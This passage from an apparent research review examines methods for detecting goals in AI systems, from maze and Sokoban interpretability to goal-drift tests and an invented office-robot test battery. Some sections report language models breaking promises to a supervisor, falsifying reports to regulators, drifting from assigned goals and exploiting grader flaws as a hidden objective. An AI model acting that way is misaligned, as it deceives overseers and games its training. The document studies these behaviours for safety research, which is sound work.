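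The proof depends on strong assumptions. The agent must always choose optimally, and its reward must depend only on where it is and stay the same in every environment. The experimenter must know all the possible places and see what the agent would do in each. Amin and Singh also simulated a less powerful experimenter, who could only build walls on a grid of 100 squares. On average, even the best estimate from a single maze was wrong by more than 5 for at least one square, when the highest possible reward was 10.

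Arghal and colleagues think these assumptions are unlikely to hold for language-model agents, which make mistakes and may not generalise perfectly to new environments. A language model may also recognise an artificial environment as a test and behave differently. Amin and Singh's result is still a good reason to design environments in which candidate goals conflict, but such tests may not identify a language model's goal.

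### Predicting an agent whose goal is known

Knowing an agent's goal may not be enough to predict what it will do. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, consider an agent that always tries to maximise a known measure of success. Its world model correctly predicts the results of its decisions in the training environment. An observer can see those decisions and results but not the world model.

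In the main example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, A and B.

In training, treatment A cures 2 of every 5 patients and treatment B cures 3, so the system prescribes B. It then has to treat patients who also take a second drug, which improves their blood pressure.

Only 2 of every 5 training patients had blood pressure that good. B cured both of them and A cured one. Nobody has seen how the other 3 would respond with better blood pressure, so the system's world model could contain any answer. Two of the possible world models make these predictions for patients on the second drug:

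| World model | Cured by A | Cured by B | System prescribes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 in 5 | 4 in 5 | B |
| Second | 4 in 5 | 2 in 5 | A |

Both models fit all the training results. B leads by one patient among the 2 whose responses are known, and the other 3 could add or subtract up to three. The system's estimate of B's advantage could therefore be anywhere from

(1 − 3) / 5 = −0.4 to (1 + 3) / 5 = 0.8

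Because this range includes zero, the observer can't rule out either prescription. If 4 of the 5 training patients had had good blood pressure, and B had cured two more of them than A, the one remaining patient couldn't have reversed B's lead. An agent is therefore easier to predict when the new conditions were common in training. Observing it in several environments also helps. But if the agent learns only that something about the patients will change, the observer can't rule out any decision.

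The prediction becomes even less certain if the agent may be pursuing something other than the known measure. If the system has its own idea of health, which is met in at least 90% of cases where a patient is cured, the range widens to between −0.64 and 0.82. If the observer doesn't know how the system's idea of health relates to cures, the range runs from −1 to 1, so past behaviour doesn't narrow the prediction at all.

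An unexpected action in a new environment can come from an unexpected goal or an unexpected belief. The CoinRun agent may have ignored the coin because coins didn't matter to it, or because it didn't recognise a coin that wasn't next to the wall. Heyes and Dickinson's separate criteria for belief and desire address the same problem in rats.

### Keeping an assigned goal

People usually give language-model agents written goals, so researchers can also test whether an agent sticks to a known goal. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) measured *goal drift*, the tendency to deviate from an assigned goal over time.

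The agent managed a simulated investment fund, buying and selling shares every quarter. Its instructions gave it a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund. In some runs, it also received emails and news articles that favoured a competing goal, such as profit, but never directly told it to change its goal. The drift score for purchases was

share of budget spent on suitable stocks without pressure − share spent on them with pressure

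An agent that spent 80% of its budget on low-emission companies without pressure and 60% under pressure scored 0.2. A score of 0 meant no drift, and the maximum was 1.

Arike and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, with 20 runs in each condition. Agents with the goal of maximising profit scored 0.51 to 0.93 under pressure to reduce emissions. Those with the goal of reducing emissions scored 0.25 to 0.37 under pressure to make a profit. All of them drifted significantly less when their instructions stressed that the assigned goal was their "one and only goal".

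In a harder test, the agents first had to pursue profit as a means of reducing emissions later, then return to their original goal once the fund reached a certain size. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never scored above zero for drift in its purchases in 240 runs, even after 64 quarters of pursuing profit. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters. The agents were generally worse at selling shares they no longer had a reason to hold than at avoiding the wrong purchases.

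This resembles outcome devaluation, because profit stops being useful once the fund is large enough. An agent that keeps pursuing profit behaves like an overtrained rat that keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants. However, the agents' weights didn't change during the test, so any "habit" must have come from the record of earlier steps in their input.

Arike and colleagues tested what in that record mattered by replacing the profit phase with filler text of the same length. This mostly produced much less drift, so distance from the original instructions was not the main cause. They then kept the messages to the agent but replaced its replies with random strings. Drift increased with the number of these replies, which suggests that the agents were copying the pattern of their own past behaviour. The evidence is only suggestive, because most of the correlations with the original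 drift scores were not statistically significant.

An agent that drifts may have lost track of which phase it was in rather than acquired a new goal. Everitt and colleagues try to separate this kind of lack of ability from goal-directedness. The four models date from 2024, and Arike and colleagues advise against using their test to compare newer ones because it was already too easy for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They also did not test for goals that a model might have acquired in training.

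### Giving copies of a model opposite beliefs

A model might learn the goal of getting high scores from its *grader*, the automated process that scores its answers during reinforcement learning. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intended, this model behaves just like one whose goal is to do what they intended. More varied tasks separated the goal of reaching the coin from the goal of reaching the right-hand end, but they may not separate these two goals, because the grader decides the reward in every task.

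In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measured *reward-seeking*, the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. To change those beliefs, they trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers. One copy read that the grader rewarded completing tasks at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other copy read the reverse.

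Both copies then took a test in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, although they needed it to complete a coding task. Different goals predict different patterns of behaviour:

| What the model pursues | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion |
|---|---|---|
| The grader's approval | Breaks promise | Keeps promise |
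| The leadership's approval | Keeps promise | Breaks promise |
| Honesty, whoever wants it | Keeps promise | Keeps promise |
| Completing the task, whoever wants it | Breaks promise | Breaks promise |

An ordinary test covers only one column, so a model that keeps its promise might be honest or might think honesty earns reward. Comparing the copies shows which belief its behaviour depends on.

Højmark and colleagues had first tried changing the models' beliefs about one party at a time, but the models drew conclusions about the other parties too. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured a certain coding style, concluded that the leadership must favour it too, and adopted it. Putting the two parties' preferences in direct conflict prevents this. The researchers used documents instead of describing the grader's wishes in the prompt because a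 model may disbelieve the prompt or recognise a test. One model chose the users' preference, reasoning that graders would reward it for doing so.

Researchers applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one reinforcement-learning run, which included no safety training. An early version broke its promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion, and 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For the late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed a similar pattern.

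The researchers also used harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. They tested every possible pair from the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law, which required 36 retrained models for each of four stages. On average across 14 coding tests, the models increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, whichever party it was paired with. Results for pairs without the grader changed much less. The shift towards the grader was clear in some tests and uncertain in others.

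To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. On short programming problems, the method correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please. But on three other tests, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader, perhaps because the original model already did.

They also tested two models that another organisation had trained in a way that led them to cheat on programming tasks. The average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 percentage points before that training to 86 after it in one model, but only from 2 to 15 in the other. Cheating alone does not show that a model is reward-seeking. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives the example of a game-playing agent that earned reward by spinning its boat in circles but had no concept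 of what was rewarding it. A reward-seeker, by contrast, may avoid cheating because it expects the grader to notice.

The main finding comes from a single training run and may not apply to other models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Højmark and colleagues had warned that such a result would be hard to interpret. The model may not be reward-seeking, or the documents may not have changed its beliefs enough to affect its behaviour.

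The o3 results are better evidence of a goal than anything in CoinRun. The documents described what the grader rewarded but never showed a model acting on it, so the late version could not have copied the behaviour from them. It used new information to choose between quite different actions, much as a rat stops pressing a lever after its first experience of illness. This suggests that something in the model represents what the grader rewards and helps to select the model's actions.

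The experiment does not show whether the model pursued approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, and the definition of reward-seeking covers both. It also does not show that the goal is explicit, because Højmark and colleagues changed only the model's beliefs. A test for an explicit goal would change the goal while keeping the beliefs fixed.

### The comparison with ape-language research

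Some of the o3 versions wrote out reasoning about how to satisfy a grader, but such passages may not be direct evidence of a goal. Summerfield and colleagues (2025) warn that studies of scheming could repeat the mistakes of 1970s research on whether apes could learn language. Those researchers relied too much on anecdotes, attributed human traits to the animals too readily and lacked a clear theory of what they were testing.

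The warning applies to the published passages of o3's reasoning, which Højmark and colleagues say they selected as striking examples. It applies less to their main results, because they defined reward-seeking before measuring it, counted how often models acted in each way under opposite conditions, and tried the method on models whose aims they knew. A sceptic could still object that "belief" and "seeking" suggest a more human-like mind than the results justify. The results show that the late version's actions depended heavily on information about its grader, which could be true even if the model has no human-like desires.

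### Varied training and general goals

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) presents a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a model can succeed at a task either through a habit that works only there or through a general strategy that works everywhere. At first, it is 1,000 times as likely to use the habit. Training consists of 1,000 updates, and the weight of each approach doubles after every 50 updates on tasks where it works:

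| Kinds of task | Growth of each habit | Growth of the general strategy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2²⁰ | 2²⁰ | Habit still leads by 1,000 to 1 |
| 2 | 2¹⁰ | 2²⁰ | About even |
| 10 | 2² | 2²⁰ | General strategy leads by about 260 to 1 |

If training is split evenly among ten kinds of task, a habit that works for only one kind is reinforced by a tenth of the training, while a general strategy such as reward-seeking is reinforced by all of it. *Physics of RL* describes a more detailed toy model with a similar result. Even if reward-seeking is very rare at first, sufficiently diverse training can make it dominant.

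This further supports the weak claim about explicit goals, because a general method can require less training as well as less storage. But a general strategy need not contain a separable goal, and the calculation gives no reason to expect one general strategy over another. Following the user's instructions, doing what the developers intended and pleasing the grader may all work in every task. Training can favour one of these strategies only where they lead to different rewards, and when the grader makes a mistake, a model that pleases the grader gets more reward.

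The o3 results fit the prediction but do not test it, because Højmark and colleagues compared stages of one training run without varying the range of tasks. A direct test would train several copies of a model with the same amount of computing power on 1, 10 or 100 kinds of task, then test each copy under opposite beliefs about what its grader rewards. If the prediction is right, the copies trained on the most kinds of task should most often do what they believe the grader rewards.

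## Evidence from inside AI systems

Højmark and colleagues changed what o3 believed about its grader, but they did not look for a goal inside the model. Researchers who can read and edit a network's internal activity can look for one, and may settle questions that behaviour alone leaves open. Their evidence comes in three grades:

1. Decoding: a probe can read an outcome from the network's internal activity.
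2. Fit: the network behaves as it should if it is pursuing the decoded outcome.
3. Redirection: changing the internal activity makes the network pursue a different outcome, as predicted.

Suppose a delivery robot copies the address on each order into a billing record. A probe could read "hospital" from the record before the robot drove to the hospital, so decoding and fit would both succeed on every trip. But changing the record to "library" would only send the bill to the wrong place, because the robot takes its destination from the order, not the record. Only trying to redirect the robot would reveal this. Redirection is also part of the definition of an explicit goal representation.

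However, an edit can redirect behaviour without changing a goal. If someone swaps the hospital and the library on the robot's map, the robot will arrive at the library, but only because it believes the hospital is there. If someone edits its route, it may reach the hospital by another street. An edit shows an explicit goal only if it changes the outcome while the robot's map and driving skills stay the same.

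### A network that looks for cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined one of the cheese-seeking agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained. During training, the cheese was always within the 5 by 5 squares at the top right of the maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top right.

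The researchers ran the network in about 5,000 mazes where the paths to the cheese and the corner split. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. A simple statistical model that used three distances, such as the distance from the fork to the cheese, predicted the network's choice in 82.4% of cases. The network was more likely to go to the cheese when it was close in a straight line, even after the researchers controlled for walking distance. They concluded that the network had two goals and that the maze's layout influenced which one it pursued.

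About halfway through the network, its activity forms 128 channels, each a grid of 16 by 16 numbers that corresponds roughly to the maze. Mini and colleagues saw high values where the cheese was in 11 of these channels. To check that the network used this information, they replaced the activity in the 11 channels with activity from another maze. The network's preferred move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The second result shows that the channels also carry a little information about other things. The 40% may understate the channels' influence, because a new cheese location can lie in the same direction as the old one.

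They then set one of the 32,768 numbers to a high value, at a place of their choosing. The network often went to that part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. The edit worked less well for places far from the usual route to the top right. The researchers measured success by averaging the probability of each correct move on the direct path to the chosen square. In small mazes without cheese, the average was 0.647 with one channel edited and 0.695 with all 11. At 0.695 per move, the network would complete a ten-move path without a wrong move only about 3% of the time (0.695¹⁰ ≈ 0.026), although it could still arrive after a mistake. Putting real cheese on the square worked better than either edit, which suggests that other parts of the network also track the cheese.

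Another method was to record the network's activity in a maze with and without cheese and take the difference. Subtracting this difference made the network much less likely to go to the cheese, but adding it had no effect. With a similar edit for the top-right corner, adding the difference drew the network to the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the network away. Each edit worked in only one direction, unlike a thermostat's dial, which can be turned up or down.

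These edits are good evidence of a partly separable state, because they redirected the network without retraining and it could still navigate mazes. It is less clear that this state is a goal. The edited channels may encode where the cheese is, while the tendency to approach cheese is built into the rest of the network. In that case, the edits change the network's information about the maze rather than its goal. Mini and colleagues found that subtracting the cheese difference often had the same effect as preventing the network from detecting the cheese. The corner edit comes closer to changing a goal, since it strengthens a competing tendency without moving the cheese. But the researchers derived it by altering the maze's layout, so it too may change the network's information about the maze.

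### Plans in Sokoban networks

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a grid until every box is on a target square. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the level impossible. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a network that had learned the game from reward alone, without a built-in planner or world model.

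The researchers trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. The probes did much better when given the network's activity than when given the board itself, so the network had already done some of the computation needed for these predictions. The decoded predictions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. These paths grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the network sometimes replaced an obvious route that turned out to be blocked. When the researchers made the network wait for five steps before moving, the decoded plans became more accurate.

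Bush and colleagues tested whether they could redirect the network in levels that offered a short route and a long one. The network normally took the short route. They edited its activity to mark the short route as one it would never use and the first step of the long route as planned. In 200 levels with two routes for the player, the network solved the level by the long route 90% to 99% of the time, depending on which layer they edited, compared with 28% to 34% for random edits of similar size. In 200 levels with two routes for a box, it did so 56% to 81% of the time, compared with 4% to 32% for random edits.

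The network therefore has a plan that researchers can locate and change. But the edits changed only how the network reached the outcome, since the boxes still ended up on the targets.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) tested a similar network on harder levels and measured how often an edit changed the network's behaviour as intended. Their best-case figure counts an edit as successful if any of the alternatives they tried worked.

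| What the edit changed | Average success | Best case |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in which a box would move | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction in which the player would move | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box the player would move next | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target would receive a box next | 4.6% | 13.2% |

Changing the next target is the edit most like changing a goal, and it had the least effect. The probe for the next target was also the least accurate of the four, so the researchers may have edited the wrong state.

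When researchers stopped forcing the network to follow a poor plan, it usually formed a better one and followed it. This persistence despite internal interference suggests that something other than the edited plan kept the network working towards the targets.

The network also sometimes walked in a circle early in a level without touching a box, even though every move reduced its reward. During these circles, its decoded plan grew by about 2.0 squares per step, compared with 1.4 at other times. When the researchers let it wait for six free steps at the start, about 75% of the early circles disappeared. The circling seems to have given the network more time to plan, but a measure based only on efficient movement would treat it as a lapse in goal pursuit.

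Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then worked out much of how the network builds its plans. They found they could read the plan directly from individual channels, without probes. Each of these path channels stands for a direction, and a high value at a square means that a box there will move that way. Editing the box channels changed the network's next move as intended 86% of the time. The network builds a plan in four steps:

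1. It starts a path at each box and each target.
2. It extends each path square by square.
3. Where a path hits an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase the part that doesn't work.
4. Where two paths compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

The researchers used this knowledge to improve the network. Multiplying the weights that extend paths by 1.4 enabled it to solve a 40-by-40-square level, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 levels.

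They call the network a mesa-optimiser, Hubinger and colleagues' term for a trained network that searches for ways to achieve an explicit objective. The label is debatable. The 2024 paper tentatively concluded that the network does not generate several plans and choose the one with the highest value, but the 2025 paper found that paths compete, which resembles a search. An explicit objective is harder to find. Several channels mark where the targets are, but the rule that boxes belong on targets seems to lie in the weights that start paths at the targets.

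The network's preference for short routes is implicit. It lost 0.1 points per move in training, but its path channels don't record a route's length. The network chooses a short route because the parts extending from the route's two ends meet sooner. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the network choose the longer of two routes.

The network thus has an explicit plan and explicit target locations, but its aim appears to be at least partly implicit, like that of the courier who only goes to the depot. This fits Belrose and Pope's doubts about a "goal slot", though a network with only one job has little need for such a slot.

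### GPT-OSS-20B in a grid world

Language models do many different tasks, so an internal goal that can change should be more useful to them. Arghal and colleagues looked for one in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, as it moved through grids ranging from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares. They gave the model each grid as text, with A for its position, G for the goal and # for walls, and told it to get from A to G in as few steps as possible.

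When two equally short routes led to the goal and one of them passed a useless key, the model also tended to pick up the key, doing so in 67% of runs. A model with no preference might have done so in about half, so the tendency was moderate. It may still have hurt performance, because the model reached the goal in 71.4% of these runs, compared with 75.5% without the key. The researchers suggest that the prompt's goal may conflict with an association from training, since keys usually mean progress in games.

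They then trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity just before it began to reason. The probes classified each square as the model, the goal, a wall, open space or padding outside the grid. A small neural network classified about 70% to 76% of squares correctly, but a linear probe reached only 39% on the grids where the neural network did best. The decoded maps were coarse. They usually marked the goal, but often marked its neighbours too, and they showed walls poorly. Even on the largest grids, the top prediction for the goal's or the model's position was less than two squares off on average.

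Accuracy fell from 75% before the model's reasoning to 60% after it, while the model's next move became easier to decode, rising from 41.5% to 66.5%. For sequences of five or more moves, the probe did better using activity from before the reasoning, but it still got all five moves right only 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. The model seems to start with a rough picture of the grid and a vague plan, and to end with information mainly about its next move.

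To test whether the model's moves fit its decoded maps, Arghal and colleagues worked out the best moves on each map and compared them with the moves the model made. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the decoded map. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9% were optimal on the decoded one. The researchers suggest that many of the mistakes came from an imprecise picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

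About 87% of the model's moves were optimal on the real grid, slightly more than on the decoded map, so the decoded map does not fully explain what guided the model. Some of the model's mistakes would also probably match the map by chance. If the goal lies up and to the right on an open grid, two of the four possible moves are optimal, so a random move would match half the time. Allowing several possible positions for the goal and the model improved the fit, but it also made more moves count as optimal.

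The attempt to redirect the model mostly failed. The researchers took pairs of 7 by 7 grids that required different moves because the goal or the model's position had changed, and copied internal activity from one grid's run into the other's. In 456 runs that changed a single layer, the model's move never changed. Copying activity in all layers at once did change the move, but only when done at the parts of the text that described the grid or at the point just before the answer. Neither result identifies a separate representation of the goal, because replacing all the activity for the grid's description is almost the same as showing the model a different grid, and replacing it just before the answer may copy over a finished decision.

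The failure doesn't show that the model has no explicit goal. The researchers tried only three layers, one at a time, and the relevant information may be spread across several layers. As Steiner pointed out, an explicit representation doesn't have to be stored in one place.

The decoded maps have a more basic limit as evidence. The prompt included the goal's location, and a model that understands a prompt will represent much of its content. A probe that finds G may therefore have found only a fact about the grid, just as a probe that finds a wall does not show that reaching the wall is the model's goal. A probe would probably find G just as easily if the instruction were to avoid it. Evidence that the model had adopted G as its goal would have to come from a state that changed with the instruction while the map stayed the same.

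### World models and the goals they serve

The coarse maps in GPT-OSS-20B and the path-building weights in the Sokoban network suggest that trained systems learn something about how their environments work. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that some agents must do so. The theorem covers agents that can reach many multi-step goals in an environment with a finite number of situations, each reachable from every other. Someone could reconstruct a world model from such an agent's choices.

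Suppose an experimenter wants to reconstruct the unknown probability P that pushing a door opens it. The experimenter tells an agent to choose one of two goals and then push the door 100 times. The agent steps left to choose the goal that the door opens at most k times, or right to choose the goal that it opens more than k times. A competent agent steps right when k is low and left when k is high. If it switches at about k = 70, P must be about 0.7. The experimenter can repeat this for every action in every situation.

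The error in each reconstructed probability is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Here n is the largest number of sub-goals the agent can handle in sequence, and δ is the largest fraction by which its success rate may fall short of the best possible. If P = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 for an agent that can handle 101 sub-goals and about 0.02 for one that can handle 1,001. The better an agent is at long tasks, the more accurate its world model must be. Richens and colleagues also proved that agents that optimize only for the immediate result of an action need no such model.

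*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random and can't see everything. For random agents, the theorem requires δ to be below one half. If δ were one half or more, an agent in the door example could toss a coin to decide between left and right. It would succeed half the time, which would be good enough, but its choices would reveal nothing about the door.

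The theorem challenges Brooks's view that intelligent behaviour needs no model of the world, but it does not show that agents store goals. It treats an agent as a rule that takes in a goal and the history so far and gives an action, so the goal comes from outside, like the instruction in GPT-OSS-20B's prompt. The theorem's method works out the environment from the behaviour and the goal, whereas inverse reinforcement learning works out the goal. The method takes the goal as given, so it can't be used to find where the agent stores that goal.

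"Contains" also has a weak meaning here, which is that someone could work out the world model from the agent's choices. Richens and colleagues say that their proof does not show whether the agent uses the model to plan. For example, the grid agent's complete table of moves shows which move leads to each neighbouring square, so anyone with the table could draw a map of the grid. Yet the agent has no separate map and never predicts anything. The theorem therefore supports the claim that flexible agents need information about what their actions do, but leaves open whether they need an explicit goal.

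### Classifiers for goal-directedness

Other researchers have tried to detect goal-directedness itself without first naming a goal. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, start from the idea that a goal-directed policy looks more like one that pursues some reward than like one picked at random. They define its goal-directedness as

G = P(policy | chosen to do well on a random reward) / P(policy | chosen at random)

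These probabilities would be hard to calculate directly, so the researchers train a classifier on equal numbers of both kinds of policy. If the classifier gives a probability p that a policy was chosen to do well on a reward, then G = p / (1 − p), so a policy with p = 0.8 scores 4. In small artificial environments with 10 situations and 4 actions, the most useful clue was how often the policy stayed where it was. Goal-directed policies did so less often and kept more options open.

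A second version compares policies trained on a sparse reward, which only a few situations provide, with policies trained on a dense one. An agent with a sparse reward often has to look far ahead to get it. Xu and Rivera applied this idea to the language model Llama-2-7B, which they trained on worked answers to maths problems. Some copies learned from every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer, and others from only ten tokens or one. A classifier learned to distinguish sparse from dense training using the model's internal activity. It also correctly ranked copies trained on a different set of maths problems from sparsest to densest (one token, ten tokens, all tokens).

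This shows that the amount of feedback in training leaves a detectable trace, but the link with goals is much weaker than in the small environments. An agent may have to plan many moves to reach a distant reward. A model that gets feedback on one random token doesn't have to plan further ahead than one that gets feedback on all of them, because the task is the same. The classifier may therefore detect how the model was trained without detecting anything about a goal.

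Rajcic and Søgaard object to such classifiers, arguing that systems can implement the same goal in many different ways. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to identify each network's task from its weights. The classifier did no better than chance, and they concluded that networks do not encode goals directly.

Their experiment is a poor test of Xu and Rivera's method, because it used weights instead of internal activity. Networks with very different weights can compute the same thing. For instance, ten internal units can be reordered, along with their connections, in 10! (about 3.6 million) ways without changing the network's behaviour. A classifier trained on only 1,000 networks may miss whatever they have in common. Still, the experiment shows that a probe that works on one network may fail on another, so researchers can't assume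 that a detector trained on known goals will work on an unknown one.

Rajcic and Søgaard also suggest that a system may represent something other than its goal. They cite research by El-Gaby and colleagues in which neurons in mice tracked how far the animal had progressed through a task. Rajcic and Søgaard interpret this to mean that a mouse could use the signal to reach several different outcomes without representing any of them. A progress signal does not by itself specify a place. But something must determine what counts as progress, and that could be either a goal representation or the learned structure of the task.

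### Hidden objectives and descriptions in words

In the GPT-OSS-20B study, the goal was in the prompt. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) investigated a goal that came from training. They taught a language model about flaws in reward models, the automated graders used in training, and then trained it to exploit some of those flaws. One supposed flaw was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. The model also began to exploit flaws that it had read about but had never been rewarded for exploiting. The late version of o3 similarly acted on new information about its grader.

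Four teams who did not know the objective then tried to discover it, and three succeeded. Those three had access to the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send the model questions. The successful teams combined behavioural tests and searches of the training data with tools that split a network's activity into simpler features. Their success shows that internal access can help to uncover an unstated goal, but not how much the internal tools contributed, because the teams could also search the training data. The teams also only had to describe the existing objective correctly, not find a state that would give the model a different objective when changed.

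Some newer tools translate a network's internal activity into written descriptions. Unlike someone training a probe, an investigator using these tools doesn't have to decide in advance what to look for.

When a tool translates a model's internal activity into a description such as "the model is trying to please its grader", it is decoding that activity, and the result may not explain the model's behavior. The description could reflect text about graders that the model has processed, or the tool could have added a plausible motive. Researchers would have to edit the activity to find out whether the description identifies a goal. They would check whether the model stops trying to please its grader while its skills and its beliefs about the grader stay the same.

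## How to test an AI system for robust goal pursuit

Editing a network's activity is one way to test whether a system pursues an outcome, but no single test rules out every other explanation of the behaviour. A convincing procedure combines several interventions for which the competing explanations predict different results.

### An invented agent and five explanations of its success

In this imaginary example, a language model controls a robot in a simulated office building, with a standing instruction to earn as many points as it can. A screen at the reception desk displays the name of an object. The robot can fetch the object, which earns a point, or skip the request. Each trip uses battery power worth a tenth of a point, so the robot loses points if it fetches something worthless.

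In training, the agent fetched a medical kit and a torch thousands of times each. The kit always hung under a green sign in room 7, upstairs. The agent also explored the building without any requests, so it could learn where other things were and how the equipment worked. Researchers then froze its weights. It now brings the kit almost every time, and at least five explanations fit:

- **Memorised route:** the request sets off a fixed series of moves that ends in room 7.
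- **Cue:** the agent heads for the green sign and takes whatever hangs under it.
- **Learned responses:** the agent has learned a suitable move for each familiar situation. In an unfamiliar one, it makes the move that suited the most similar situation it knows.
- **Separable goal:** the agent keeps a changeable record of the object it is after, picks that object by its current worth, and uses its knowledge of the building to plan how to get it.
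- **Story or character:** the language model continues the text as stories about helpful robots usually go, or plays such a robot.

The story explanation applies only to systems trained on text. It also overlaps with the separable-goal explanation, because a model that plays a determined robot may keep a record of the robot's goal. But under the story explanation, the fetching depends on the character, so a model playing a different character might leave the kit where it is, even given the same facts.

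### Six interventions

Researchers can copy an AI agent exactly, so they can try each intervention on a fresh copy that has learned nothing from the other tests. They also give the agent no points during a test, to keep it from learning as it is tested.

They first lock a door on the usual route, where the robot can't see the green sign. A robot with a memorised route stops there, and one that follows the sign has nothing to follow. A robot with learned responses may still get round the door, because it met locked doors in other corridors during training.

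Next, the testers close the stairs once the robot has gone up, so it can get the kit to the desk only by sending the kit down in a small goods lift. The robot saw the lift working while exploring but never used it on an errand. A robot that plans can work out that the lift will help. In a control version, the lift goes only to the roof, and a robot that still uses it is probably just trying anything new.

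The researchers separate the kit from its cue by hanging the kit in room 12, moving the sign to room 3 and leaving room 7 empty. The agent's instructions include an up-to-date list of where everything is. The room the agent goes to indicates what it was following. Moving the coin served the same purpose in CoinRun.

The test devalues the kits at the desk, away from the errand, as in the original procedure with rats. The agent hands over 20 kits from a crate and earns nothing, while torches from another crate still earn a point each. Its weights stay frozen, so it can learn about the change only from the record of these exchanges in its input. When the screen next shows a request for kits and torches, an agent that picks objects by their current value should skip the kits and still fetch the torches.

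In the interruption test, the researchers stop the robot halfway through a trip, have it count chairs on another floor, and let it continue from there. A robot that repeats a memorised series of moves will end up in the wrong place. A robot with learned responses can carry on, because its responses cover that floor and the request is still in its input. In a harder version, a porter brings the kit to the desk during the delay, and a second kit would earn no reward. An agent that keeps track of the outcome should then abandon the errand.

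Finally, the researchers change the internal state that seems to carry the goal. They record the state produced by a request for an umbrella, then copy it into the network while the screen shows a request for the kit. The agent has seen the umbrella but never fetched it, so the edit can't just trigger a practised routine. If the agent brings the umbrella by a sensible route and retains the kit's location, the researchers have redirected it. Redirection is the strongest of the three grades of internal evidence.

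| Intervention | Memorised route | Cue | Learned responses | Separable goal | Story or character |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock a door on the usual route | Stops at the door | Gets lost | Takes a practised detour | Takes another route | Takes another route |
| Make the lift the only way down | Ignores the lift | Ignores the lift | Ignores the lift | Uses the lift | Uses the lift |
| Move the kit and the sign apart | Goes to room 7 | Goes to room 3 | Goes to room 7 | Goes to room 12 | Goes to room 12 |
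| Make kits worthless | Fetches kits | Fetches kits | Fetches kits | Skips kits | Skips kits |
| Interrupt and relocate the robot | Goes astray | Goes astray | Resumes | Resumes | Resumes |
| Replace "kit" with "umbrella" inside the network | No umbrella | No umbrella | No umbrella | Fetches the umbrella | May fetch the umbrella |

Five explanations make ten pairs. An intervention separates a pair if the two explanations predict different results:

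| Intervention | Explanations it can't tell apart | Pairs it separates |
|---|---|---|
| Locked door, or interruption | Route and cue; learned responses, goal and story | 6 |
| Lift, worthless kits, or internal edit | Route, cue and learned responses; goal and story | 6 |
| Kit and sign apart | Route and learned responses; goal and story | 8 |

If the table's predictions hold, the locked door and moved sign tests are enough to distinguish nine of the ten pairs. But the predictions are less certain than the table suggests. For example, an agent with varied training may have learned to go to whatever room the list gives, and would then find the kit in room 12 without having a separable goal. The lift, worthless kits and internal edit tests check for this in different ways. None of the six tests reliably distinguishes a separable goal from a story.

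### How a sequence of results shifts the odds

Suppose the researchers start out thinking that learned responses are ten times as likely as a separable goal. After each result, they multiply the odds by this ratio:

probability of the result with a separable goal / probability of the result with learned responses

With invented probabilities, four results might change the odds as follows:

| Result | With a separable goal | With learned responses | Ratio | Odds for a separable goal |
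|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | | | | 0.1 to 1 |
| Gets round the locked door | 0.90 | 0.45 | 2 | 0.2 to 1 |
| Uses the lift | 0.70 | 0.10 | 7 | 1.4 to 1 |
| Skips kits but fetches torches | 0.80 | 0.10 | 8 | 11.2 to 1 |
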